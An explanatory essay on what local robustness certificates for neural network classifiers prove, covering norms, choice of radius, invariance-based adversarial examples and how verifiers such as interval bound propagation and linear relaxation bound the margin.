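# What a robustness certificate around one input establishes

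## What a local robustness certificate states

A local robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same answer for one particular input and for every other input within a stated distance of it. People are interested in such proofs because even accurate networks can switch to a wrong answer after a change to the input that no person would notice.

The networks are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers (for a grey-scale photograph, the brightness of each pixel) and computes a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". The class with the highest score is the predicted class. The margin is its score minus the second-highest score. The inputs where the margin is zero, so that two classes tie for the highest score, form the decision boundary.

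### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier's answer changes but the correct answer does not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a panda photograph and a second picture that looks identical to a person but that the network classifies as something other than "panda".

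People manipulated classifiers before deep learning. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace the problem to spam filtering, where senders edit a message until the filter lets it through. Two groups turned the problem into a research field in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, reposted 2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients (the directions in which a score changes fastest) to alter inputs so that they evade a trained classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The exact minimum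 is hard to compute, so they approximated it by numerical optimisation, and found adversarial examples for every network and image they tried.

Their comparison with random noise shows why ordinary testing cannot rule out a misclassified input nearby. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, tailored changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly. Adversarial examples occupy small regions that random sampling almost never hits, so a thousand noisy copies of an image can all be classified correctly even when a misclassified input lies closer to the original than any of them.

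Searching harder for a successful attack helps up to a point, but a failed attack is evidence only about that attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how defences tested against known attacks have repeatedly failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. Ruling out all attacks requires a proof.

### The claim as a formula

Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for the given input, $X$ for the set of possible inputs and $\varepsilon$ for the radius. The claim is

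$$\forall x' \in X:\quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x') = F(x).$$

A local robustness certificate states that for every input $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the predicted class at $x'$ equals the predicted class at $x$. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives this definition, which has hardly changed since the first verifiers. The inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ make up the norm ball around $x$.

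The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring the length of the change $\delta = x' - x$. Three norms do most of the work:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any one coordinate, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L1 is the total of all the changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.

A fourth measure, L0, counts how many coordinates changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The choice of measure affects what an attack looks like. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that the smallest L-infinity attacks change every pixel slightly, while L1 attacks change only a few pixels or, in the extreme case, one.

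The formula contains no attacker and no probability, so it covers any change to the input that stays inside the ball, whether the cause is a crafted perturbation, a faulty sensor or noise. It also applies to only one input, $x$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) list this as a drawback in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, since the property need not carry over to points that nobody checked. They also object that somebody has to pick a radius for each point, and that a sensible radius deep inside a class is far too large near the border between two classes.

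### A linear example

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and chooses between two classes. Its margin in favour of the first class is $3a + 4b - 5$. It chooses the first class when the margin is positive and the second when it is negative. At the point (1, 1.5), the margin is 3 + 6 − 5 = 4. How far can the input move before the answer changes?

Changing the first coordinate by $u$ and the second by $v$ makes the margin $4 + 3u + 4v$. The input reaches the boundary when $3u + 4v = -4$, and the smallest change that achieves this depends on how one measures size.

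- In L2 the shortest route runs straight at the boundary, directly against the weights (3, 4). Each unit of travel lowers the margin by $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the distance is 4/5. The path ends at (0.52, 0.86).
- In L-infinity both coordinates can move by the full amount at once, and the second movement costs nothing extra. Lowering each by $t$ removes $3t + 4t = 7t$ from the margin. The distance is 4/7, about 0.57.
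- In L1 the two coordinates share one budget. The best use of it is to spend everything on $b$, which has the larger weight. Each unit removes 4, so the distance is 1, and the path ends at (1, 0.5).

At exactly these distances the two classes tie, so strictly speaking the certificate holds for every $\varepsilon$ below them.

Hein and Andriushchenko give the general rule that a linear classifier's exact radius in the $L_p$ norm is the margin divided by the $L_q$ norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest such value over all rival classes. For weights of size 3 and 4, the margin is therefore divided by 7 for an $L_\infty$ radius (the $L_1$ norm, 3 + 4), by 5 for an $L_2$ radius (the $L_2$ norm), and by 4 for an $L_1$ radius (the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the larger weight).

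The three radii describe the same classifier at the same point, so 1 is not a better result than 4/7. The L1 ball of radius 1 is a diamond, and the L-infinity ball of radius 4/7 is a square. Raising $a$ by 0.9 alone gives a point inside the diamond but outside the square, while raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by 0.55 each gives a point inside the square but outside the diamond. A radius without its norm therefore does not identify a set of inputs. The example has no L0 certificate, because changing $b$ alone from 1.5 to 0 reduces the margin to −2.

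The L-infinity arithmetic may also help explain why image classifiers are so vulnerable to small changes. The divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which grows with the number of coordinates. If a linear classifier on a 784-pixel image has weights of size 1 and the same margin of 4, changing each pixel by about 0.005 can erase the margin. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable primarily because of their linear nature.

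A real network is not linear throughout, so its margin falls more steeply in some places than in others. The proof has to bound that steepness over the whole ball, and the bound is usually an overestimate. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the true distance to the decision boundary. The size of the perturbation in a successful attack is an upper bound.

### A stable answer can be wrong

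The right-hand side of the formula compares $F(x')$ with $F(x)$, and the true class does not appear in the formula. If the point (1, 1.5) really belongs to the second class, the arithmetic above still holds, and the wrong answer has an L2 certificate of just under 0.8. Brau and colleagues point out that when a model is confidently wrong at $x$, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

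The certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model assigns to a different class. That input may be an adversarial example, or it may be the clean original if the certified input is itself the product of an attack. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the field because papers often describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which presumes that the certified input is clean and correctly classified.

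The linear classifier shows how this can happen. At (0.4, 0.7), the margin is −1 and the classifier chooses the second class, which we assume is correct. An attacker adds 0.6 to the first coordinate and 0.8 to the second, a change of Euclidean length 1, which moves the input to (1, 1.5). The classifier's answer is now wrong, but the altered input has the same certificate as an unaltered input at that point.

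Cullen and colleagues also describe a degenerate classifier that returns one class with the same confidence for all inputs. It can be certified at every point but is useless. Certification is harder for a classifier that distinguishes between classes, because inputs close to the decision boundary, on either side, have radii close to zero. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, train a classifier on five one-dimensional points, all of which it classifies correctly. Its threshold is about 0.6946, so the training point at 0.7 has a radius of about 0.005.

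To conclude from stability that the network is correct throughout the ball, one also needs to know that its answer at $x$ is right and that every input in the ball has the same true class as $x$. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) explicitly assumes the second condition and leaves the user to specify a region where it holds. This assumption is hard to avoid because nobody has a formal specification of what makes a picture a picture of a car, so invariance around known examples is used instead. If the user specifies too large a region and it includes an input of another class, the certificate proves that the network gets that input wrong.

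### Proved, refuted and unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and searches for the proof. It is sound if it never certifies a property that is false of the mathematical model it analyses. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or produces a counterexample, which is a specific $x'$ inside the ball with a different predicted class. An incomplete verifier may stop without doing either. Mangal and colleagues warn that its failure to certify does not imply that an adversarial example exists.

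Suppose a verifier for the linear classifier uses the bound that the margin falls by at most 10 per unit of L2 distance, when the true figure is 5. It certifies radii below 4/10 and returns "unknown" for both 0.6 and 0.9. The classifier is robust at radius 0.6 but not at 0.9, where a complete verifier would return a counterexample such as (0.46, 0.78), which has a margin of −0.5. Anyone can check that point by measuring its distance from (1, 1.5) and running the classifier on it. The "unknown" results don't distinguish the two cases, so recording both as "not robust" would be wrong for radius 0.6.

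Brau and colleagues make a related distinction between being robust and being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier with tiny margins is the opposite case, because its exact radius takes only one division to compute but is too small to be useful.

The first verifiers that could handle networks of practical interest appeared in 2016 and 2017. Earlier tools handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Huang and colleagues divided the region around an image into finitely many steps and searched them exhaustively, layer by layer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected that such a result holds only if the finite set faithfully represents the continuous region. Their own method treats the region as continuous and applies to networks built from ReLU nodes, which pass positive values through and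 turn negative ones into zero. Reluplex searches for an input within the radius that the network labels differently, and either finds one, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists, which is the certificate.

The Reluplex paper reports tests on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. One network was tested at five inputs, with L-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At the first input, Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05 and a proof at 0.025, so the largest radius at which the network is robust there lies between those values. At the fifth, it proved robustness at all five radii, taking 6 seconds for the smallest and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for the largest. Reluplex ran out of time on a different kind of property, that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is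 large, so it neither proved nor disproved that property. The paper also proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case. It acknowledges that the implementation's floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee soundness.

Two other approaches appeared in 2017. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* added a linear approximation of the whole network to speed up the search, but reported that the method was still fragile and prone to timeouts on hard properties. Hein and Andriushchenko divided the margin by a local bound on the slope around each input. Their contribution was a formula that yields a radius directly, without a search. They presented their guarantees as the first for individual inputs, though Reluplex had appeared three months before.

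### Certification in training, on a test set and in use

"Certified" can refer to three different activities, which Mangal and colleagues separate by the stage at which they happen.

In certified training, developers build a certification procedure, or a heuristic that makes later certification easier, into the training loss. Proofs then tend to succeed at larger radii for the resulting network, but training alone does not certify any particular input. The procedure has to be differentiable and fast enough to run over thousands of batches, which excludes many verifiers.

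After training, developers can run a verifier over a labelled test set and report verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model is both correct and certified at a stated radius. The labels let them exclude wrong answers that are stable. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the verifier certifies 600 of those, refutes 200 and times out on 100. Verified robust accuracy is 60%. The share of images on which the model is correct and robust is between 60% and 70%, depending on the 100 unresolved images, and only a better verifier or a longer run can narrow that range. Verification can be slow even for a small image network, for which Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that took up to five minutes per input and finished on at most 80% of inputs.

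Inference-time certification runs the procedure on each input as it arrives. The system returns the predicted class if the proof succeeds and otherwise abstains, in which case the operator can reject the input or pass it to a person. The input has no label to compare with, so the procedure checks only whether the prediction is stable, and it usually has to finish in real time. Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is useful mainly for networks trained with it in mind, because the procedures fast enough for live use are incomplete and give loose bounds on other networks.

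## Choosing the norm and the radius

Someone has to choose the norm and the radius before verification, because the verifier takes both as given. The ball they define should contain the altered inputs that the user worries about, and every input in it should have the same correct answer as the input at the centre. These requirements can conflict, because a ball large enough to meet the first may also contain inputs from another class.

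A sensible order of work is:

1. Describe the expected changes in the units in which they occur, such as degrees, metres or grey levels.
2. Choose a norm that fits the way those changes combine across coordinates.
3. Set the radius from a tolerance or a requirement, and convert it into the units that the network receives.
4. Look for inputs inside the ball that have a different correct answer, and shrink the ball if there are any.
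5. Run the verifier at that radius and report the result, including a failure.

If the ball has to shrink, some of the expected changes fall outside it, and the user needs another safeguard against those.

The verifier runs after the norm and radius are chosen because software can also search for the largest radius at which the proof succeeds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual method, which resembles a binary search. If a counterexample exists at 0.064, the next query is at 0.032, then at 0.016 or 0.048, and six queries narrow the gap to 0.001. This works because a smaller ball lies inside a larger one, so a proof at one radius covers every smaller radius. The largest provable radius is useful information about the network, but if somebody finds it first and then adopts it as the requirement, the network is certain to pass.

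### Converting between norms

L-infinity suits errors that have a separate limit in each coordinate, such as rounding. L2 suits a limit on the total size of a change, however the change spreads over the coordinates. People often certify in one norm and need a guarantee in another, and converting between them can make the guarantee much weaker.

Take a change $\delta$ to an input with $d$ coordinates. The largest squared coordinate is at most the sum of all the squares, and the sum is at most $d$ times the largest. Taking square roots gives

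$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

Suppose a certificate covers an L2 radius of $r$ around an input with $d$ coordinates. It also covers any change of L-infinity size up to $r/\sqrt{d}$, because such a change has an L2 length of at most $r$. Guaranteeing a larger L-infinity radius would require knowing more about the network, because moving every coordinate by $t$ produces a change of L2 length $t\sqrt{d}$, which exceeds $r$ when $t$ exceeds $r/\sqrt{d}$. Conversely, an L-infinity radius of $\varepsilon$ guarantees an L2 radius of only $\varepsilon$, since a slightly longer change could fall entirely on one coordinate.

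The table applies this to three common image sizes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Input | Coordinates | L-infinity radius guaranteed by L2 36/255 | L-infinity radius guaranteed by L2 0.5 | L2 radius needed to cover L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 1.29/255 | 4.55/255 | 0.88 |
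| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 0.65/255 | 2.30/255 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 0.09/255 | 0.33/255 | 12.17 |

A stored image usually has whole levels from 0 to 255, so the smallest change to a pixel value is 1/255. An L-infinity guarantee of 0.33/255 therefore covers no altered image. The L2 certificate it comes from still covers many, because within its radius of 0.5, one value can change by 127 levels, or more than 16,000 values can change by one level each. The network may also be stable over a larger L-infinity ball, but showing that requires a separate proof.

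Using a larger L2 radius is not a simple solution, because L2 length doesn't distinguish faint noise from a change to the image's subject. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 ball needs a radius of about 12 to cover all changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the image's 150,528 coordinates, averages only about 0.05 per coordinate and looks like faint grain.

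### Radii taken from earlier papers

Four radii recur in work on small images: 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, and 36/255 and 0.5 in L2. The L-infinity values are common in large part because of benchmarks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers began studying norm-bounded changes on MNIST because it is simple, and robustness to such changes then became a standard benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose results the public RobustBench leaderboard tracks.

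Reusing a radius lets readers compare methods, which is a good reason to do it in a methods paper. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) state in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that they chose their radii to match those of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. But matching radii for comparison doesn't show that they suit an application.

If two papers each trained one model, a gap between their results at the same radius may come from the random seeds used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report extreme variance in certified robustness between models that differ only in the seed. Training several models per method would help, and so would publishing more than one number per model. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* observes that researchers generally measure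 accuracy at one upper bound on the perturbation, and proposes further analyses. If researchers published the certified radius of every test input, readers could apply their own requirements.

Apart from convention, the four radii are not equally well justified. A change of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels out of 255, which is easy to see, so only an argument that the correct label stays the same could justify it. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range and could at least plausibly be justified as invisible. The L2 radii look larger than they are. A radius of 36/255 allows one input value to change by 36 levels, or 1,296 values to change by one level each.

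### Changes that people do not notice

Mangal and colleagues recount that researchers originally kept norm balls small so that people would not notice the change. If a person cannot tell two pictures apart, the correct label for one is also correct for the other. But showing that people cannot tell them apart requires evidence about people, which a small norm does not provide. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small L2 changes to high-resolution photographs fooled people, even though researchers often describe such changes as mostly unnoticeable.

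Mangal and colleagues defend small norm balls on different grounds. They accept that real attackers may go outside the ball, but treat stability inside it as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. On this view, the radius must be small enough that a changed answer is plainly a fault, but it need not match any attacker's budget, and the certificate rules out only changed answers within that radius.

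Some authors instead treat the radius as a measure of how hard an attack would be. Cullen and colleagues reject this because attackers can use the certificates themselves to guide an attack. An attacker can learn from a large radius that small changes are useless, but the radius does not measure how hard an attack with larger changes would be.

### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

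Tramèr and colleagues looked for inputs that a robust model gets wrong because it is too stable. They call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. A change within the radius alters the correct class, but the model's prediction stays the same. One example turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels.

To make the altered images, the researchers took 100 random MNIST test images for each norm. For each one, they found the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts that don't change which digit it shows, and used it to build an altered image within the allowed distance. They also made some examples by hand. Human labellers then judged the results. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a label that differed from the original.

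At an L-infinity radius of 0.3, the automated attack changed the label humans gave the image in 21% of cases, and the manual attack did so in 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. The rate for unaltered images was 0%.

The pixel values help explain the jump between radii of 0.3 and 0.4. Ink is near 1 and background is near 0. With a radius of 0.3, an attacker can fade the old strokes to 0.7 and draw new ones at 0.3, so the old digit still dominates. With 0.4, the old strokes are at 0.6 and the new ones at 0.4, a difference of only 0.2. At 0.5, we don't need labellers to see that the radius is too large, because a uniformly grey image lies inside the ball around every image. Two images of different classes then cannot both have a certificate, whatever the classifier.

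Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a verified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On their altered images within that radius, the model agreed with human labellers in 60% of cases for the automated attack and 12% for the manual one. In the manual attack, people gave 88% of the images a new label, while the model kept its original label for all of them. The proof was sound, but the label it guaranteed was now wrong for most of these images. Models that were more robust to ordinary attacks disagreed with people more often, and even training for radii below 0.1 made models worse on these images than undefended ones.

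Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different correct class. A certificate with a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ covers at least one input that the model misclassifies. A smaller radius avoids this but leaves out any changes longer than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ that preserve the correct class, such as faint noise over a whole photograph. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that avoids both problems is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, every input would be closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything correctly.

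On MNIST the evidence is strong for 0.4 and serious for 0.3, although 100 images is a small sample and the attack searches for the worst case. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is less direct. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model that reaches 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, then showed people a small number of the altered images that fooled it. They estimate that people would score about 90%, because roughly 10% of all the altered images no longer fit their original labels, including a horse that people no longer labelled as one. If all of these images are among the 26% that the model got wrong, they account for almost four in ten of its apparent errors.

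That estimate is specific to the network the attack targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images altered to fool a robust network deceived people more easily than images altered to fool an ordinary one. Other attacks at 8/255 may therefore change the label more or less than a tenth of the time. The study does establish that we can't assume the label stays the same at a radius of 8/255.

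### Distance between classes

One way to check the radius without human labellers is to measure how far each labelled example lies from the nearest example of a different class. The radius should be well below that distance.

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made such measurements on four image datasets. They call a dataset r-separated if examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and they found that $r$ was much larger than the radii typically used in experiments. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on this data. If an input is less than $r$ from an example, every example of another class is more than $r$ away, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example is correct throughout the open ball of radius $r$ around each example. They also built networks that were both highly accurate and highly robust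 on some of the datasets.

Yet Tramèr and colleagues found a different digit inside the ball in at least a fifth of their attempts. The results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Yang and colleagues measured distances between pictures in a dataset, while Tramèr and colleagues built pictures that no dataset contains but that people can still read. On the straight line from a 3 to the nearest 5, the picture may stop being a 3 long before it reaches the 5. The distance to the nearest example of another class is therefore an upper limit on a defensible radius, but staying below it, or below half of it, does not guarantee that the label holds.

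The check works well for rejecting a radius. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied it to 13 datasets. Eight were fully separated. In the other five, which contained examples with very similar features but different labels, 68% to 97% of the points were separated. Removing at most 17% of the points left 84% of the datasets separated with $r$ of at least $10^{-5}$. A separation of $10^{-5}$ satisfies the definition but would not support any useful radius.

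*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) applies the same idea to random corruptions. The smallest distance between classes in the dataset is also a cautious choice here, since one mislabelled or ambiguous pair can bring it close to zero. Setting a separate limit for each input avoids this, but the verified accuracy then no longer refers to a single radius.

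### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

An unsuitable ball can also make a network look worse than it is. The verifier reports a violation when it finds an input that changes the network's answer, even if a person would agree with the new answer. Afzal and colleagues show an image labelled 0 that already resembles a 6. When the verifier alters it slightly, the network switches to 6, which few people would call a fault.

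To measure how often this happens, they ran αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three networks for each dataset. The radii were 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. There were thousands of counterexamples, too many to inspect by hand, so they used other neural networks in place of the expert, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of these networks predicted it.

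Over all networks and radii, they count 190 acceptable answers among 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%). Their printed rates, 6.9% and 1.95%, match only one network per dataset at radius 0.03. They also checked the panel's decisions by hand for those two networks. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 answers the panel accepted were real errors, and 44 of the 647 it rejected were reasonable. After correction, the rate is 11.4% for MNIST (79 of 695) and 5.7% for CIFAR-10 (35 of 615). The paper prints 12.86% for MNIST, which does not fit its own counts.

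Around nine in ten of the counterexamples were therefore genuine, so failures at these radii still count against a network. But the finding suggests inspecting the images before counting failures. The MNIST radii here are already at most a sixth of the customary 0.3, so shrinking the ball further would not help much if the original image is ambiguous.

Afzal and colleagues change the property instead. They let the panel assign a set of acceptable labels to the original image, such as 1 and 7, and have the verifier search for a counterexample whose label is outside that set. On one MNIST network at radius 0.03, the number of successful proofs rose from 294 to 307. The new certificate is weaker because it establishes only that the network's answer stays within the set. That may be enough for sorting old documents, but not for reading the amount on a cheque, where the network must not mistake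 a 1 for a 7.

### Inputs with physical units

Much of this difficulty is unique to images, where nobody can specify which pixel changes preserve the subject. A network input such as a speed or a temperature has units, and its sensor usually has a stated accuracy. If a thermometer is accurate to ±0.5 °C, the certificate should cover 0.5 °C in each direction, whether or not anyone would notice the change.

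*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller for centimetre-scale gliders that imitate the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The network takes six numbers describing the drone's motion and position and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight path. These inputs have very unequal ranges. Pitch runs from −0.93 to −0.07, while horizontal position runs from 0.48 to 41.7. An L-infinity radius of 0.05 in the original units would be almost 6% of the pitch range but only 0.12% of the position range.

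The researchers therefore rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, so that a given radius covers the same fraction of each input's range. A radius of 0.05 then corresponds to 0.043 in pitch and about 2.06 in position. This treats the inputs more evenly, but it may not match the accuracy of the sensors. Suppose pitch is accurate to ±0.02 and position to ±0.1. On the rescaled inputs, these tolerances are 0.023 and 0.0024. A common radius of 0.023 covers both, but it also requires stability under position errors of up to 0.96, almost ten times the sensor's error. A common radius of 0.0024 covers only a tenth of the pitch error.

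A ball can also contain physically impossible combinations of input values. The properties in the glider study include constraints between inputs, of the form $x_i \le c\,x_j$, but not every verifier can handle those. Without such constraints, a verifier may return a counterexample that could not occur in flight.

Checking the correct answer is easier here than with images, because Kessler and colleagues trained their network to imitate a conventional feedback controller, and anyone can run that controller on an altered state and compare the outputs. Requiring the network's output to stay constant would make no sense, since it is a number rather than a class, so they verify a limit on how far it can move for a given change in the input.

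Tabular data often mixes numbers with categories, such as occupation, that have no intermediate values. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a separate budget for each, with an L2 radius for the numerical fields and a limit on how many categorical fields can change. In a sanity check on census records with a linear classifier, more than 30% of records were classified correctly and certified at an L2 radius of 1.9 when no category could change. When two could change, no record was certified beyond a radius of 0.75. A robustness claim about such data has to give both budgets, because neither alone defines the set of inputs it covers.

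### A different width for each feature

The natural region for unequal tolerances is a box with its own width in each direction. The linear classifier from the previous section has weights 3 and 4 and a margin of 4 at the point (1, 1.5). If $a$ can move by up to $s$ and $b$ by up to $t$, the smallest margin in the box is $4 - 3s - 4t$. With tolerances of 1 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, it is $4 - 3 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the answer is stable throughout the box. An L-infinity ball would need a radius of at least 1 to cover this box, but the largest radius that can be certified is just under 4/7.

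Li, Ji and colleagues distinguish three kinds of box in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*. A uniform box has the same width for every feature, so it is an ordinary L-infinity ball. A non-uniform box can have a different width for each feature but extends equally far on both sides of the input. An asymmetric box can extend further on one side. Their example is a classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 that changes its answer at 0.5. Around the input 0.3, the symmetric region runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and the asymmetric one from 0 to 0.5. In the linear example, raising $a$ or $b$ only increases the margin, so an asymmetric box could extend upwards without limit.

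A user who knows the tolerance of every feature can check the box those tolerances define with a single verifier query. Without tolerances, one can search for the largest box that can be certified, but "largest" must be defined. Li and colleagues maximize the sum of the logarithms of the widths, which is equivalent to maximizing the volume. Volume is a risky target when there are many features. Doubling ten widths multiplies it by 1,024, so a box can lose 99.9% of its width in an eleventh feature and still gain volume. If the eleventh feature is the one that varies in practice, the certificate for the larger box is almost useless.

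Boxes of maximum volume are also hard to compute. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, cite recent results that rule out finding them in reasonable time, and prove that no algorithm built on calls to a verifier can find them efficiently, even if the calls take no time. They propose maximizing a measure they call the apothem, which in geometry is the distance from the centre of a regular polygon to its side. The number of verifier calls then grows only linearly with the diameter of the input domain. In a preliminary comparison on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the shortest edge of their boxes was at least twice as long as in existing work. The shortest edge is a more useful measure than volume when any feature might change.

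*Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows how much the shape of the region affects the difficulty of the search. For L-infinity balls, the number of steps grows only logarithmically. For boxes whose widths can vary independently, finding the best certified box is intractable, but a verifier can still guarantee a valid box that cannot be widened further without becoming invalid. Many such boxes can exist around one input. In the linear example, half-widths just under (1.2, 0.1) and just under (0.4, 0.7) both use up the margin, and neither box contains the other. A certificate for such a box should therefore list every width and the rule the search used to choose among the boxes.

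## Proving the certificate with a deterministic verifier

To prove a certificate, a verifier must show that the smallest margin in the ball is above zero, so verification is a minimisation problem.

Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute a lower bound instead. A positive bound proves robustness, while a negative one leaves the answer "unknown".

Four methods are easiest to compare on one small network, with two inputs and two ReLU nodes:

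$$m(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

At the point (1, 0.5) the nodes receive 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1. When $a+b$ and $a-b$ are both positive, $a$ cancels out and the margin is $2b$. If only $a-b$ turns negative, the margin is $a+b$, which is still positive. The smallest change that brings the margin to 0 is therefore lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0, so the exact L-infinity radius is 0.5.

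### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it goes as follows:

1. The input $a$ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.8.
2. The sum $a+b$ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the difference $a-b$ between −0.1 and 1.1.
3. The ReLU leaves the range of the sum alone and cuts the range of the difference to 0 to 1.1.
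4. The margin is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

The true minimum is 0.4, so the network is robust at this radius, but IBP returns "unknown". Its bound is $1 - 4\varepsilon$ for any radius $\varepsilon$ up to 0.75, which is positive only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25.

The calculation loses half of the radius because it uses two incompatible values of $a$. The sum reaches 0.9 only when $a$ is 0.7, and the difference reaches 1.1 only when $a$ is 1.3. IBP treats the two nodes as independent. In a deep network this error can grow with every layer.

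IBP's advantage is that it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps each node as a formula in $a$ and $b$, so that shared terms can still cancel. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the sum $a+b$ is positive throughout the ball, so its ReLU has no effect. The difference $z = a-b$ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the ReLU bends at zero. The margin subtracts this node, so the proof needs an upper bound on it. A straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range provides one:

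$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \tfrac{11}{12}(z + 0.1).$$

Putting this into the margin gives

$$m(a,b) \ge a + b - \tfrac{11}{12}(a - b + 0.1) = \frac{a + 23b - 1.1}{12}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $a = 0.7$, $b = 0.2$, where it equals 0.35. That is positive, so the point has a certificate at radius 0.3. The bound is 0.05 below the true minimum because the line lies above the ReLU. For radii between 0.25 and 0.75, the bound is $1.25 - 3\varepsilon$, so the method succeeds up to a radius of 5/12, or about 0.417.

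If the margin added the node instead of subtracting it, the proof would need a line below the ReLU. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. A bad slope can give a looser bound than IBP. With $\alpha = 1$, the node's lower bound is −0.1, while IBP gives 0. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, carries such lines through all the layers, and a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent.

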